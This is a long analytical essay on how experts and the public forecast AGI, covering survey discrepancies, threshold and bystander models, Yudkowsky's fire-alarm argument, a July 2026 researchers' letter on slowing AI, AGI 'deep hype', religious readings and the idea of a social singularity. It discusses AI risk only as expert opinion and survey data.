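In December 2024 AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading venues, and analysed 1,580 answers. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) describes the results, which came out in September 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute questioned its panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with unusually good forecasting records, in April and May 2026. By late July, about 1,800 people on Metaculus had made forecasts about "weakly general" AI and about 1,900 about the harder version. The table also includes a group whom Epoch AI studied because they had made forecasts about AI progress in 2025.

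| Group | What has to happen | 50% date |
|---|---|---|
| Published researchers | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2042 |
| Published researchers | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply | 2098 |
| Forecasters of 2025 progress | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | 2030 |
| Institute's experts | Most of the panel agree that AGI exists | 2050, if before 2100 |
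| Institute's superforecasters | Most of the panel agree that AGI exists | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Metaculus | "Weakly general" AI passes four tests | August 2028 |
| Metaculus | "General" AI passes four harder tests | October 2032 |

The published researchers' two answers are hard to reconcile. Occupations consist of tasks, so a machine that did every task better and more cheaply could also do every job. The date for every occupation should therefore be no later than the date for every task, but it is 56 years later. The survey team doesn't know why the gap is so large. Perhaps "every occupation" makes people picture nurses and judges, while "every task" brings to mind things computers already do. A journalist could accurately report either date as what researchers expect.

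AI Impacts also varies the form of the question, asking some people for the year by which a milestone has a given chance of happening and others for the chance that it will happen by a given year. Someone with consistent probabilities would give matching answers to both. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that such changes in the question produce substantially different results, and that surveys of experts may include too many people who are optimistic about their own field.

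Forecasts also depend on who is asked. The forecasters Epoch studied gave a date 12 years earlier than the published researchers did for much the same event. Most were fairly new to the field, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* describes their question as covering only cognitive tasks, whereas Epoch thinks it included robotics, so even specialists disagree about what these people were predicting. The forecasters were roughly right about benchmark scores in 2025, which is some reason to take them seriously. AI Impacts probably has the opposite problem, because the leading companies now publish less and their staff are likely to be underrepresented.

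The Forecasting Research Institute's median date of 2050 assumes that the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median expert gave that an 80% chance, which implies roughly a 40% chance of agreement by 2050. The definition of AGI was also demanding, since the AI has to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

Another of the institute's questions caused more confusion. In 2025 it described slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030 and asked what share of the panel would eventually choose each description. The average answer for "rapid" was 23%, which summaries reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress. An expert who was certain that progress would be moderate might still expect 23% of colleagues to call it rapid.

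In 2025 a quarter of the panel's experts gave AI an 81% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, while another quarter gave it 30%. The lower forecasts now look too cautious, because Claude played a part in proving the Riemann hypothesis, which is one of those problems, though it is debatable whether this counts as AI "solving" it.

In AI Impacts' surveys, researchers' forecast for when machines will be able to do every task moved from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. The biggest change came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Smaller groups revise their forecasts faster. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites a November update from the AI Futures Project titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All".

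People who work at AI companies expect more from AI than the public does. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that 91% of Anthropic's staff but only 39% of US adults expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. More than half the staff thought it would be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of US workers. Staff have seen the most capable models in use, but people who expect rapid progress are also more likely to join such a company, and software engineers may be judging from the kind of work AI does best.

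### Turing's forecast about opinion

The institute asks when most of its panel will agree, so its question is partly about acceptance. Alan Turing did something similar in the 1950 paper that introduced the imitation game. He considered the question "Can machines think?" too meaningless to discuss, but predicted that by the end of the century the use of words and educated opinion would have changed so much that one could "speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted".

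This is a criterion of acceptance because it concerns what people say and expect others to say. Whether machines actually think does not determine whether it is met. People often change how they use a word without settling a theory of what it describes. For decades they have spoken of a computer's "memory" without objecting that it differs from human memory.

In the poll closest to Turing's forecast, YouGov asked 1,110 US adult citizens from 16 to 20 July 2026 whether AI can currently think better or worse than the average person. 33% said better, 29% said worse and 25% said about the same. The four-point gap between "better" and "worse" is no larger than the poll's margin of error, so opinion was about evenly split.

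The wording of the question presupposes that AI thinks. Someone who believes that machines don't think might have chosen "worse" or declined to choose, so the poll can't establish how many Americans believe that machines think. But a mainstream polling company put the question to the public in those words, and 87% of people gave a comparison. This is good evidence that the use of words has changed as Turing expected, though probably later than he thought.

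Answers also depended on whom YouGov compared AI with. People said by 52% to 19% that AI thinks better than Donald Trump, and the figures for Joe Biden were almost the same. Democrats and Republicans were each more likely to rate AI above members of the other party than above members of their own. Some people were evidently using the question to give their opinion of politicians. When YouGov asked about specific abilities, AI led people by 44% to 18% on factual questions but trailed by 25% to 37% on creative ones.

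People who believe that AI thinks well may still not want it to act alone. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026) found that fewer than 30% of Americans said generative AI could make the right decisions without human supervision. A poll asking the public whether AGI exists would be even harder to interpret, because many people don't know the field's vocabulary. YouGov found in April that only 34% of Americans, and 41% of daily AI users, correctly identified what "LLM" (large language model) stands for.

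The second half of Turing's forecast, that people would not expect to be contradicted, has not come true for the stronger claims. Based on the July figures, someone who told five random Americans that AI thinks better than the average person would have an 82% chance of reaching at least one who believes it thinks worse. Musk's declarations draw public replies from Marcus or LeCun within days. The forecast is harder to judge for the weaker claim that machines think at all, because none of these polls asked what people expected others to say. A proper test would ask graduates whether they would expect an objection if they said at work that AI thinks.

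### How opinion can tip

Opinion can change much faster than the evidence if people decide what to say partly by watching others. The sociologist Mark Granovetter described how this can happen in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), using a riot as his main example. In his model, each person has a threshold, the number of others who must join before they do.

Suppose 100 people will each join a riot once a certain number of others have joined, and that these thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 starts alone, which is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join. Those two are enough for the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 join. If the person with threshold 1 had threshold 2 instead, nobody would follow the first person and the riot would end with one participant, although the average threshold would have risen only from 49.5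 to 49.51.

More generally, let F(x) be the number of people with a threshold of x or less. Once x people have joined, F(x) people are willing to join, and the process stops when F(x) = x. Granovetter showed that a small change in the spread of thresholds can change the outcome sharply, even if thresholds follow a bell curve. In a crowd of 100 with an average threshold of 25, about four people join if the standard deviation is 12. If it is 13, practically everyone joins, because a few more people are willing to join early.

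The same could happen among AI researchers who are willing to say publicly that AGI has arrived, or that development should slow down, once enough colleagues have said so. A survey of average opinion would give little warning of a sudden change, and researchers who ended up agreeing might have changed their minds very little. But the model is very simplified. It assumes everyone can see how many have joined, whereas researchers pay more attention to some colleagues than to others, and they also read the evidence.

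The economist Timur Kuran distinguished what people believe from what they say. In his work on the Eastern European revolutions of 1989, he argued that many people had disliked their governments for years but hid it because speaking out was dangerous. Each protest made the next one safer, so opposition that nobody had been able to measure became visible within weeks. Kuran cites a poll taken in East Germany a few months after the Berlin Wall fell, in which 76% said the revolution had completely surprised them. That figure is striking because people usually exaggerate how well they foresaw an event.

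Researchers who doubt their employer's plans risk much less than East German dissidents did, but they may still worry about their jobs or about looking foolish. Anonymous surveys can reveal some of what they hold back. In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, 51% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power. Serious concern was therefore common well before the public warnings of 2026, though people weren't necessarily hiding it. Many may never have had a reason to bring it up. Finding out would require comparing what the same people say anonymously and under their own names.

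There could also be more sceptics than public debate suggests. Tech Brew (2025) reports on a survey of AI researchers. The team that ran it complained that a few powerful people, some of them heads of AI companies, were drowning out a wide range of views. If the team is right, executives who declare a singularity may make that belief look more common among researchers than it is.

### The smoke-filled room

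Other people's behaviour can also change what someone thinks is happening. The psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published the best-known experiment on this in 1968. While male students at Columbia University filled in a questionnaire in a small room, the psychologists let smoke in through a wall vent. They ended the trial if nobody reported the smoke within six minutes.

| People in the room | How often someone reported the smoke |
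|---|---|
| One student alone | 75% of 24 students |
| One student with two actors who ignored the smoke | 10% of 10 students |
| Three students, none of them actors | 38% of 8 groups |

If each student in a group of three had been as likely to report the smoke as a student alone, at least one would have reported it in 98% of the groups. But each saw two others who seemed calm and who may have been just as unsure.

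The students who stayed silent told Latané and Darley that they had decided the smoke wasn't from a fire, and suggested steam, vapour from the air conditioning or a "truth gas". They didn't usually say they had been embarrassed to speak. They apparently took the others' calm as evidence that there was no fire. The groups were small and the participants were young men who had only a few minutes to decide, so the percentages themselves may not apply to a profession that has been arguing for years.

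### Whether AGI has a fire alarm

Eliezer Yudkowsky applied the smoke experiment to AI in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). In his view, the main purpose of a fire alarm is to create common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows there may be a fire, knows that the others know, and so on, so people can leave without looking foolish. He argued that AGI will have no such signal. Each new achievement, like the smoke, will be open to a less alarming interpretation, so people who wait until concern is respectable may wait too long.

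Yudkowsky supported this with cases in which inventors misjudged how close they were. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that people would not fly for 50 years, but the brothers flew in 1903. Yudkowsky also asked a panel of AI experts to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. At first nobody answered. He concluded that experts who called AGI distant had no clear idea of what AI would be able to do shortly before AGI arrived.

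Katja Grace, the founder of AI Impacts, replied in *Beyond Fire Alarms* (2021). She agreed that people in groups can fail to act on a danger, but thought the comparison overstated how much alarms help by making it acceptable to leave. An alarm also provides evidence of a fire, and people in real buildings often ignore alarms. She pointed out that people had acted on many dangers without an alarm, and that many smaller things could make concern easier to express, so nobody needs to wait for a single decisive event.

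Grace seems to have been right about how concern becomes respectable. In October 2026 Geoffrey Irving, a well-known safety researcher, wrote in Time magazine that there was about a 50% chance of everyone dying because of smarter-than-human AI (*We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving, 2026). No single event had made this possible. But people who follow AI most closely tend to expect public attention sooner than it comes. Forecasters who were roughly right about benchmarks in 2025, for example, overestimated how much the public would care about AI.

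Yudkowsky's argument is stronger when it comes to action. Someone who leaves a burning building is safer even if nobody follows, whereas a company that stops developing AI on its own may lose its lead. An alarm that everyone heard would remove the embarrassment of reacting, but the company could still fall behind. The public may also see very little of the evidence of danger. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Of the 25, 17 expected companies or governments to increasingly keep the systems best at AI research for internal use, and 20 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks.

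### The letter of July 2026

The clearest attempt to create common knowledge in 2026 was a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*, signed in July by more than 1,100 researchers at companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia. Shivam reports that they asked governments to prepare ways to slow the most advanced AI development, without necessarily using them, in case automated research began to outpace institutions. One signatory, Leo Gao of OpenAI, wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally".

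The letter was well suited to the purpose because its request was modest enough for people with different forecasts to sign, and a researcher who feared being the only worried person at work could now see colleagues' names on it. It made public that more than a thousand insiders shared a concern, but that becomes common knowledge only if most people in the field know about the letter and realise that their colleagues know too.

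The number of signatories doesn't show whether support will spread. AI Impacts had nearly 20,000 addresses for researchers who published at just six venues, so 1,100 is a small part of the field, though the signatories work at the companies that matter most. In Granovetter's bell-curve example, when around 5% of people have joined, the process could be about to stop or about to include everyone. Organisers also often collect names privately before they publish a letter, so the first 1,100 people may not have been reacting to each other.

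Better evidence would come from three kinds of data:

- The date of each signature, and whether people signed sooner after close colleagues had done so.
- Surveys from before and after the letter that asked researchers for their own view, for their guess at what share of colleagues agreed, and for what they thought those colleagues would guess.
- A record of who spoke publicly afterwards, especially people who had expressed concern only in private.

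If the letter worked, researchers' guesses about their colleagues should have moved towards the true figure, even if their own opinions stayed the same. None of the surveys described here asked for such guesses about the letter.

Two surveys of researchers, one before the letter and one after it, had different headline results but don't show a large shift in opinion, since the same group of people could have produced both. In the AAAI survey, 70% opposed pausing research until safety mechanisms were in place. In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the most advanced development. That matches the Cybernews results, in which nearly 40% wanted to slow down and 15.7% wanted a temporary suspension. Only the suspension resembles what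 AAAI asked about, and most of the Cybernews sample didn't choose it either.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) offers a possible baseline for public opinion. It reports answers to the same core questions from 1,330 US adults in February and March and from 1,320 between 16 June and 19 July, so the second survey ended at about the time the letter appeared. With samples of that size, a later survey would have to differ by roughly four percentage points to rule out chance. It would still be difficult to attribute a change to the letter, because the Hugging Face breach became public in the same month and Astra followed in September.

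The Riemann proof came closer to creating common knowledge, at least among mathematicians, who could all assume that their colleagues had heard about it. But that knowledge covered only the theorem and Claude's help with it, so Musk and Marcus could both accept the proof and still disagree about superintelligence.

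## Expectation, faith and interest

Superintelligence, unlike the Riemann proof, is still largely an expectation. Investors, engineers and governments have to decide whether to act on that expectation before anyone can check it. Sociologists have studied how people make such decisions about other technologies.

### From promise to requirement

A promise about a technology can attract money and allies years before there is anything to sell. Brown and Michael (2003) point out in *A Sociology of Expectations* that expectations matter most at that stage, when investment has to continue even though nobody has yet shown that the technology is useful.

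*Promising technology* (Van Lente, 1993) centres on the claim that promises turn into requirements. Van Lente studied three cases. In the first, expectations protected a research project at the chemical company Akzo and shaped its agenda. In the second, membrane technology grew into a field of its own around the promise of a possible future technology. The third was the worldwide race to develop high-definition television.

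He and his colleague Arie Rip described this as a cycle. Someone makes a promise that others find plausible, and funders give researchers money and time to work on it without having to show immediate results. In return, the researchers have to deliver what had been only a possibility. Organisations that ignored the promise begin to worry about falling behind.

Computer chips are the standard example. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, forecast that the number of components on a chip would double every year, and in 1975 he changed this to every two years. Chip makers later built his forecast into shared industry plans. Their suppliers knew what to deliver and when, and any firm that ignored the schedule could expect its rivals to keep to it.

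Borup, Brown and colleagues (2006) argued in *The sociology of expectations in science and technology* that expectations guide research, give it legitimacy and attract investment. Joly and Le Renard (2021) add that promises can make a new technology seem necessary. However, vague promises can hold a technology back. In nanotechnology, broad promises impressed policymakers, but companies hesitated to develop particular products because nobody had specified who would want them.

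This research explains why people invest in a technology before the evidence is available. It doesn't show that investing early is a mistake, since membranes and high-definition television both became ordinary products.

### Deep hype

Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, applies these ideas to AGI. Ordinary hype is short-lived. It makes investors feel that an opportunity is about to close, and disappointment follows if the product fails. What he calls "deep hype" is the promise to transform civilisation at some indefinite time, which can keep attracting money without ever clearly failing.

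In his account, uncertainty sustains deep hype. People disagree about what AGI is, what it would be for, when it will arrive and how it would make money. Its effects on government, the economy, relations between states, human survival and ethics are just as uncertain. Company leaders fill these gaps with "sociotechnical fictions", imagined technologies that they present with the authority of science as almost here. Venture capitalists can accept this uncertainty because they seek a few enormous returns. Their money pays for research and data centres, which make the vision seem more credible and attract more money. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI raised up to $40 billion, which he describes as the largest private funding round ever for a technology start-up, although researchers disagreed about what AGI was and whether anyone could build it.

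His evidence consists mainly of what AGI's promoters have said and written. On timing, he cites these forecasts:

| Who | When they said it | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Shane Legg | 2011 | 50% chance of AGI by 2028 |
| Sam Altman | September 2024 | Superintelligence in "a few thousand days" |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | October 2024 | Possibly as early as 2026, or much later |
| Demis Hassabis | June 2025 | AGI "will begin to happen in 2030" |

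Belsunces Gonçalves says such shifting timelines often reflect funding cycles and competition. But these timelines come from different people forecasting different things, and their dates are fairly close together. Most of them can also be checked. For example, three thousand days from September 2024 ends in late 2032. His claim that nobody can verify the promises applies much better to Hassabis's talk of colonising the galaxy than to the timelines.

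The paper is theoretical and doesn't examine how investors reached their decisions. OpenAI was already selling a popular chatbot in 2025, so investors may have been paying for that business as well as for AGI. Better evidence would come from private pitch documents, or from comparing companies that promised AGI with similar ones that didn't. Belsunces Gonçalves also confuses the events of 2023, placing an open letter of 22 March six days after a Senate hearing on 16 May.

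A larger problem is that he counts almost everything as hype, including hopes, warnings, claims that AGI is near and claims that it is far off. If every statement about AGI fits the theory, none can test it. The declarations of 2026 come closest to a test, because deep hype is supposed to keep AGI just out of reach. Altman's gradual singularity fits this well, but Huang's statement that AGI has already arrived does not, since people can look at the system and disagree.

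### The religious reading

Belsunces Gonçalves compares belief in AGI to faith, and scholars of religion have made the comparison in more detail. In 2008 Robert Geraci argued that popular books on AI by Moravec and Kurzweil follow the pattern of ancient Jewish and Christian writings about the end of the world. In those writings, believers feel out of place in a world divided between good and evil, and they expect a new world where they will have purified bodies. In the AI books, the division is between the mind and the weak biological body, and people reach the new world by copying their minds into machines.

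The anthropologist Beth Singler has studied how such ideas circulate online. One of her cases is Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment about a future AI that punishes people who knew it might exist and didn't help to build it. Some readers found this distressing. Singler compared it to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because the possible penalty for unbelief is so great.

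Other critics are harsher and compare belief in the singularity to religion. In 2008 the science journalist John Horgan called the singularity "a religious rather than a scientific vision" and quoted the novelist Ken MacLeod's phrase for it, "the rapture for nerds". Hanna and Bender write of a "robot god" that will either rescue humanity or destroy it, and recall that Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, led chants of "Feel the AGI!" at the office.

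Anthropologists who spent time with believers found more variety than these descriptions suggest. Abou Farman did fieldwork among American cryonicists, who arrange to have their bodies frozen in the hope of being revived. He traced their hopes to unsettled questions within secular science about what a mind is and when a person is dead, rather than to a disguised Christianity. Jon Bialecki studied the Mormon Transhumanist Association, whose members openly combine Mormonism with transhumanism and expect technology to help people become more like God. By contrast, Yudkowsky's 2000 principles for the early Singularitarians, activists who wanted to bring about the singularity, described it as a secular, non-mystical event.

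These studies concern small and unusually committed groups, so they provide little evidence about an engineer who signs a letter about automated research but does not want to live forever.

Kurzweil answers the religious reading by saying that he bases his forecasts on data about computing power. A more general reply is that a belief can resemble religion and still be true. Warnings about nuclear war in the 1950s sounded like religious prophecy, with fire from the sky, the end of civilisation and a remnant of survivors, but they concerned weapons that existed.

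The resemblance can still affect how much weight to give to people's belief in a claim. Suppose 90% of people would believe a claim if it were true and 30% would believe it if it were false. Learning that someone believes it then triples the odds that it is true. If the story is so attractive that 60% would believe it even if it were false, the same belief multiplies the odds by only 1.5. If 90% would, the belief is not evidence either way. The story's appeal never makes the claim less likely than it was before anyone believed it, so a critic who wants to show that the claim is false has to examine the evidence for it.

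The discount should also vary by claim. It should be large for Kurzweil's promise of greatly extended life, which nearly everyone has a reason to want, and smaller for METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has doubled, which does not promise salvation and comes with a range of error.

### When the date passes

Critics who compare the singularity to a religion often add that believers will never admit a failed prediction. They usually cite *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. The psychologists and their observers secretly joined a small group around Dorothy Martin, who had predicted that a flood would come in December 1954 and that flying saucers would rescue her followers. Neither came. The book reports that the group then held its beliefs more firmly and began to look for converts. It attributes this to cognitive dissonance,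 the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs, which people can relieve by finding others who agree with them.

In *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”*, Kelly (2025) argues from newly opened archives that this account is false and that its authors knew it. He says that Martin recanted, and that the group broke up and stopped trying to win converts. The researchers had also interfered. Bunk reports that Riecken quickly gained high status in the group, whose members called him "Brother Henry". That would be a serious flaw even if Kelly were wrong about the rest, because nobody can tell how the believers would have behaved without a respected member who was secretly studying them.

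The Debrief quotes a reader of Kelly's work who doubts that the flaws in *When Prophecy Fails* undermine the theory of cognitive dissonance as much as Kelly seems to think. Psychologists have also tested the theory in many laboratory experiments unrelated to Martin. A commenter on the forum post *Debunking When Prophecy Fails* points out that, if Kelly is right, Festinger's team responded to a failed prediction by campaigning harder for their theory, which is what they said the believers had done.

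The study therefore can't support a general rule that believers become more committed after a prediction fails. Other groups have reacted differently. William Miller's followers expected Christ to return on 22 October 1844. When nothing happened, many left the movement, but some concluded that the date was right and the event had taken place in heaven. The Seventh-day Adventist Church grew out of this second group. Historians remember the church partly because it lasted, so famous cases probably make persistence look more common than it is.

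Judging a missed date for a technology does not require a theory of how believers behave. Suppose two forecasters each give AGI an 80% chance of arriving within 40 years. One spreads that 80% evenly over the four decades. The other puts 70 percentage points in the first decade and 10 in the remaining three. If ten years pass without AGI, the first forecaster should still give it a 75% chance of arriving in the remaining 30 years, while the second should give it only 33%. A decade without AGI is therefore much stronger evidence against a forecast that confidently expected it early than against one that spread the probability evenly.

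By this reasoning, Musk's promise of AGI by 2025, which Marcus lists among his failures, counts against his sense of timing but doesn't show that AGI is impossible. A missed date is more damaging when it shows that the mechanism assumed in the forecast has failed, as von Foerster's did. The direction in which forecasts move also matters. Someone who says every year for 30 years that AGI is ten years away has a poor method, but the researchers in AI Impacts' surveys have been moving their dates earlier.

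The Adventists' solution was to keep the date and change the event, which is harder to detect. Loosening the definition of AGI, as Brockman did at Astra's launch, has much the same effect.

### Who gains

Hanna and Bender argue that talk of AGI helps technology companies collect private and public money while avoiding accountability. They say that promises of AGI helped motivate both the Stargate data-centre project and a bill in the House of Representatives that would have stopped American states from regulating AI for ten years. Belsunces Gonçalves adds that Altman, who warns about the dangers of AI, also launched Worldcoin, which offers a digital identity system for a world full of AI. Altman could therefore profit both from AI and from a remedy for the problems it causes.

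Marcus says more bluntly that outlandish claims are practically part of a chief executive's job. He also points to employers who boast of replacing staff with AI and later quietly rehire people.

These are good reasons to discount what executives say. If Altman would announce a singularity whether or not one had begun, his announcement is no evidence that it has. But as with the religious resemblance, these reasons don't make his words evidence against a singularity, and they don't affect evidence that other people can check.

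Anthropic is an unusually clear example. Its shares began trading on 19 November 2026 and rose 17% above their issue price (The Business Times, *The end might be nigh. Here, have some Anthropic shares*, 2026). The next day, Alpöge announced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The company had a great deal to gain from a famous success, but volunteers outside it found the proof correct.

Financial interest is also a poor predictor of which claims people will make. Huang sells chips to most of the AI industry, and talk of either AGI or a singularity might help his sales, yet he has said that AGI has been achieved and dismissed the singularity as made up.

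Confidence can also be honest. In a study of nuclear missile guidance, Donald MacKenzie found that the people most certain of a missile's accuracy were often committed to the programme but did not take the measurements themselves. The engineers who took them knew what could go wrong. If AI companies follow this pattern, a chief executive may sincerely be more confident in the technology than the company's own researchers are.

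The argument from interest is weakest when people make sacrifices to give a warning. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although he expected to lose shares that made up most of his family's wealth. The company later let him keep them. Accepting such a loss is good evidence that someone is sincere, but sincere people can be mistaken. Kokotajlo later helped found the AI Futures Project. According to The Business Times, its co-founder Eli Lifland wrote in November that he was very worried humanity might lose control of its future "within three to 12 months".

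A cynic could answer that warnings are also advertising, since a product that might end the world must be powerful. This is plausible when a company issues the warning and keeps selling the product, but much less so when someone resigns or asks governments to slow the whole industry down.

Anthropic's rising shares also do not show that investors disbelieve the warnings. The Business Times points out that if the fears are overblown, shareholders may make a lot of money, and if the fears are right, they will have no use for money anyway. A buyer who gave catastrophe a 30% chance might therefore pay much the same price as one who gave it none.

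Sceptics also have something at stake. Hanna and Bender have published a book, *The AI Con*. Marcus has his bet with Brundage and a reputation built on doubting the industry. The bet gives him a reason to forecast carefully, but also to judge the ten tasks strictly. Not all his views suit these interests, since he also says that superintelligence could one day escape human control unless work on AI safety improves a great deal.

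Asking what a speaker would lose by being wrong is more useful than asking who gains. American law makes a company liable for false statements of fact that mislead its investors, but courts usually excuse vague optimism, which they call "puffery". "The singularity is here" would probably count as puffery. A statement that Claude writes more than 80% of the company's merged code is specific enough to be false, so it deserves more weight, even though the same company benefits from both claims.

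### Forecasts that change what they describe

A claim can change the world if enough people act on it, whether or not it is self-interested. In 1928 William and Dorothy Thomas wrote that if people "define situations as real, they are real in their consequences". In 1948 the sociologist Robert K. Merton developed this idea into the self-fulfilling prophecy, using a bank run as his example.

Suppose a bank owes its customers £100 million. It has £10 million in cash and loans that will bring in £95 million if it waits for borrowers to repay, so it is sound. If it has to sell the loans in a hurry, it will get only £50 million for them. If a false rumour that the bank is about to fail leads customers to demand more than £60 million at once, the bank will fail and the rumour will come true.

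Performativity is a broader idea, which MacKenzie and the sociologist Michel Callon used to describe how economic theories help to create the markets they describe. MacKenzie's main case was a formula for pricing options, which are contracts to buy or sell something at a set price. When an options exchange opened in Chicago in 1973, prices often differed considerably from the formula's. Traders began carrying sheets of prices calculated with the formula, and over the next few years market prices moved much closer to it. After the crash of 1987, they departed from it again. MacKenzie suggested that investment strategies based on the same theory had helped to cause the crash, a case of what he calls counterperformativity, in which using a model makes the world less like the model.

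Forecasts of AGI could hasten it by attracting money, chips and talented people, or stop it by causing enough alarm. But belief alone can't produce AGI the way it can produce a bank run, because AGI depends on what machines can do as well as on what people do.

Belsunces Gonçalves doesn't fully address this limit. He says that sociotechnical fictions help to bring about technologies that don't exist yet, but also that AGI is a fiction because it is "not technically feasible". Promises can help to bring about AGI only if it is feasible. If it isn't, they can still help to build companies and data centres, but not AGI.

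The effect of belief therefore depends on which version of the singularity people believe in. Announcing Good's intelligence explosion can't make machines design better machines. But if a singularity is a break in human affairs, as von Neumann seems to have meant, people might cause one by preparing for it.

### The social singularity

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Petr Jedlička (2026), of the Czech Academy of Sciences, uses "technological singularity" only for a threshold in AI itself. He defines a "social singularity" as a break in society that people cause because they expect such a threshold. The break has to be strong enough to redirect how AI is developed, used or governed.

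He developed the idea in response to scenarios by Atoosa Kasirzadeh and by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, in which AI gradually erodes human control over society. Jedlička objects that these scenarios contain plenty of feedback that makes matters worse and none that slows them down, as if people would watch without resisting. He proposes several mechanisms that could change the course of events:

- People respond to what they believe AI is doing. If the public blames AI for layoffs, it matters less whether AI caused them.
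- Those who depend on the AI industry for a living may form a bloc to defend it, while those who lose work or independence organise against it.
- Early choices become hard to reverse. In 1846 the British Parliament settled a dispute between railway companies over the width of their tracks, and such standards can last for generations.
- Countries differ in their laws and institutions, so AI may spread quickly in one and slowly in another.
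- Some people grow attached to AI companions and want to protect them. Others feel that AI restricts their freedom, and resist it for that reason.

He concludes from these that the social break could come first. It might then prevent the technological singularity, making the forecast self-defeating. Alternatively, AI might reach the threshold anyway, after people had ignored or suppressed the warnings.

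The claim about order is his most useful contribution, because most writers assume that society changes only after the machines do. His historical evidence for it is weaker. The Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, did not stop mechanisation, and he concedes that the direct impact of such revolts was often short-lived. The Luddites were also reacting to machines that already existed, as were the screenwriters who went on strike in 2023 and demanded limits on the use of AI. Both cases can be explained as ordinary resistance to present harm, without any expectation of a singularity.

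Human cloning is a better precedent. After scientists announced the birth of Dolly the cloned sheep in 1997, many countries banned cloning people before anyone had done it, and there has been no verified case since. That shows anticipation can at least help to stop a technology. But few companies or armies wanted cloned people, while many want more capable AI.

The concept also lacks a threshold, since Jedlička doesn't say how large a response has to be to count as a break. He allows the mechanisms to operate over years or decades, and acknowledges that he has not turned them into a complete predictive model. As it stands, his account is compatible with a revolt, a ban, a long calm, and a sudden upheaval after a long calm.

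The events of 2026 illustrate the difficulty. Stripe's founders ran their company as though the singularity had begun, which matches part of his description, but one firm's planning is hardly a break in society. *Pacing the Frontier* was clearly a response to something its signatories expected, yet it asked governments only to prepare for a slowdown. The White House accord is voluntary. To call any of these a social singularity, someone would have to show that it changed the course of AI development, and that the reason was fear of a coming threshold rather than damage already done.

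A social singularity that succeeded would be even harder to assess. In the late 1990s, programmers repaired software that stored years as two digits and might have failed on 1 January 2000. Little went wrong, and people still argue about whether the repairs prevented a disaster or the warnings were exaggerated. They can at least compare countries that spent heavily on repairs with countries that didn't, but no such comparison would be possible if the whole world stopped building more capable AI.
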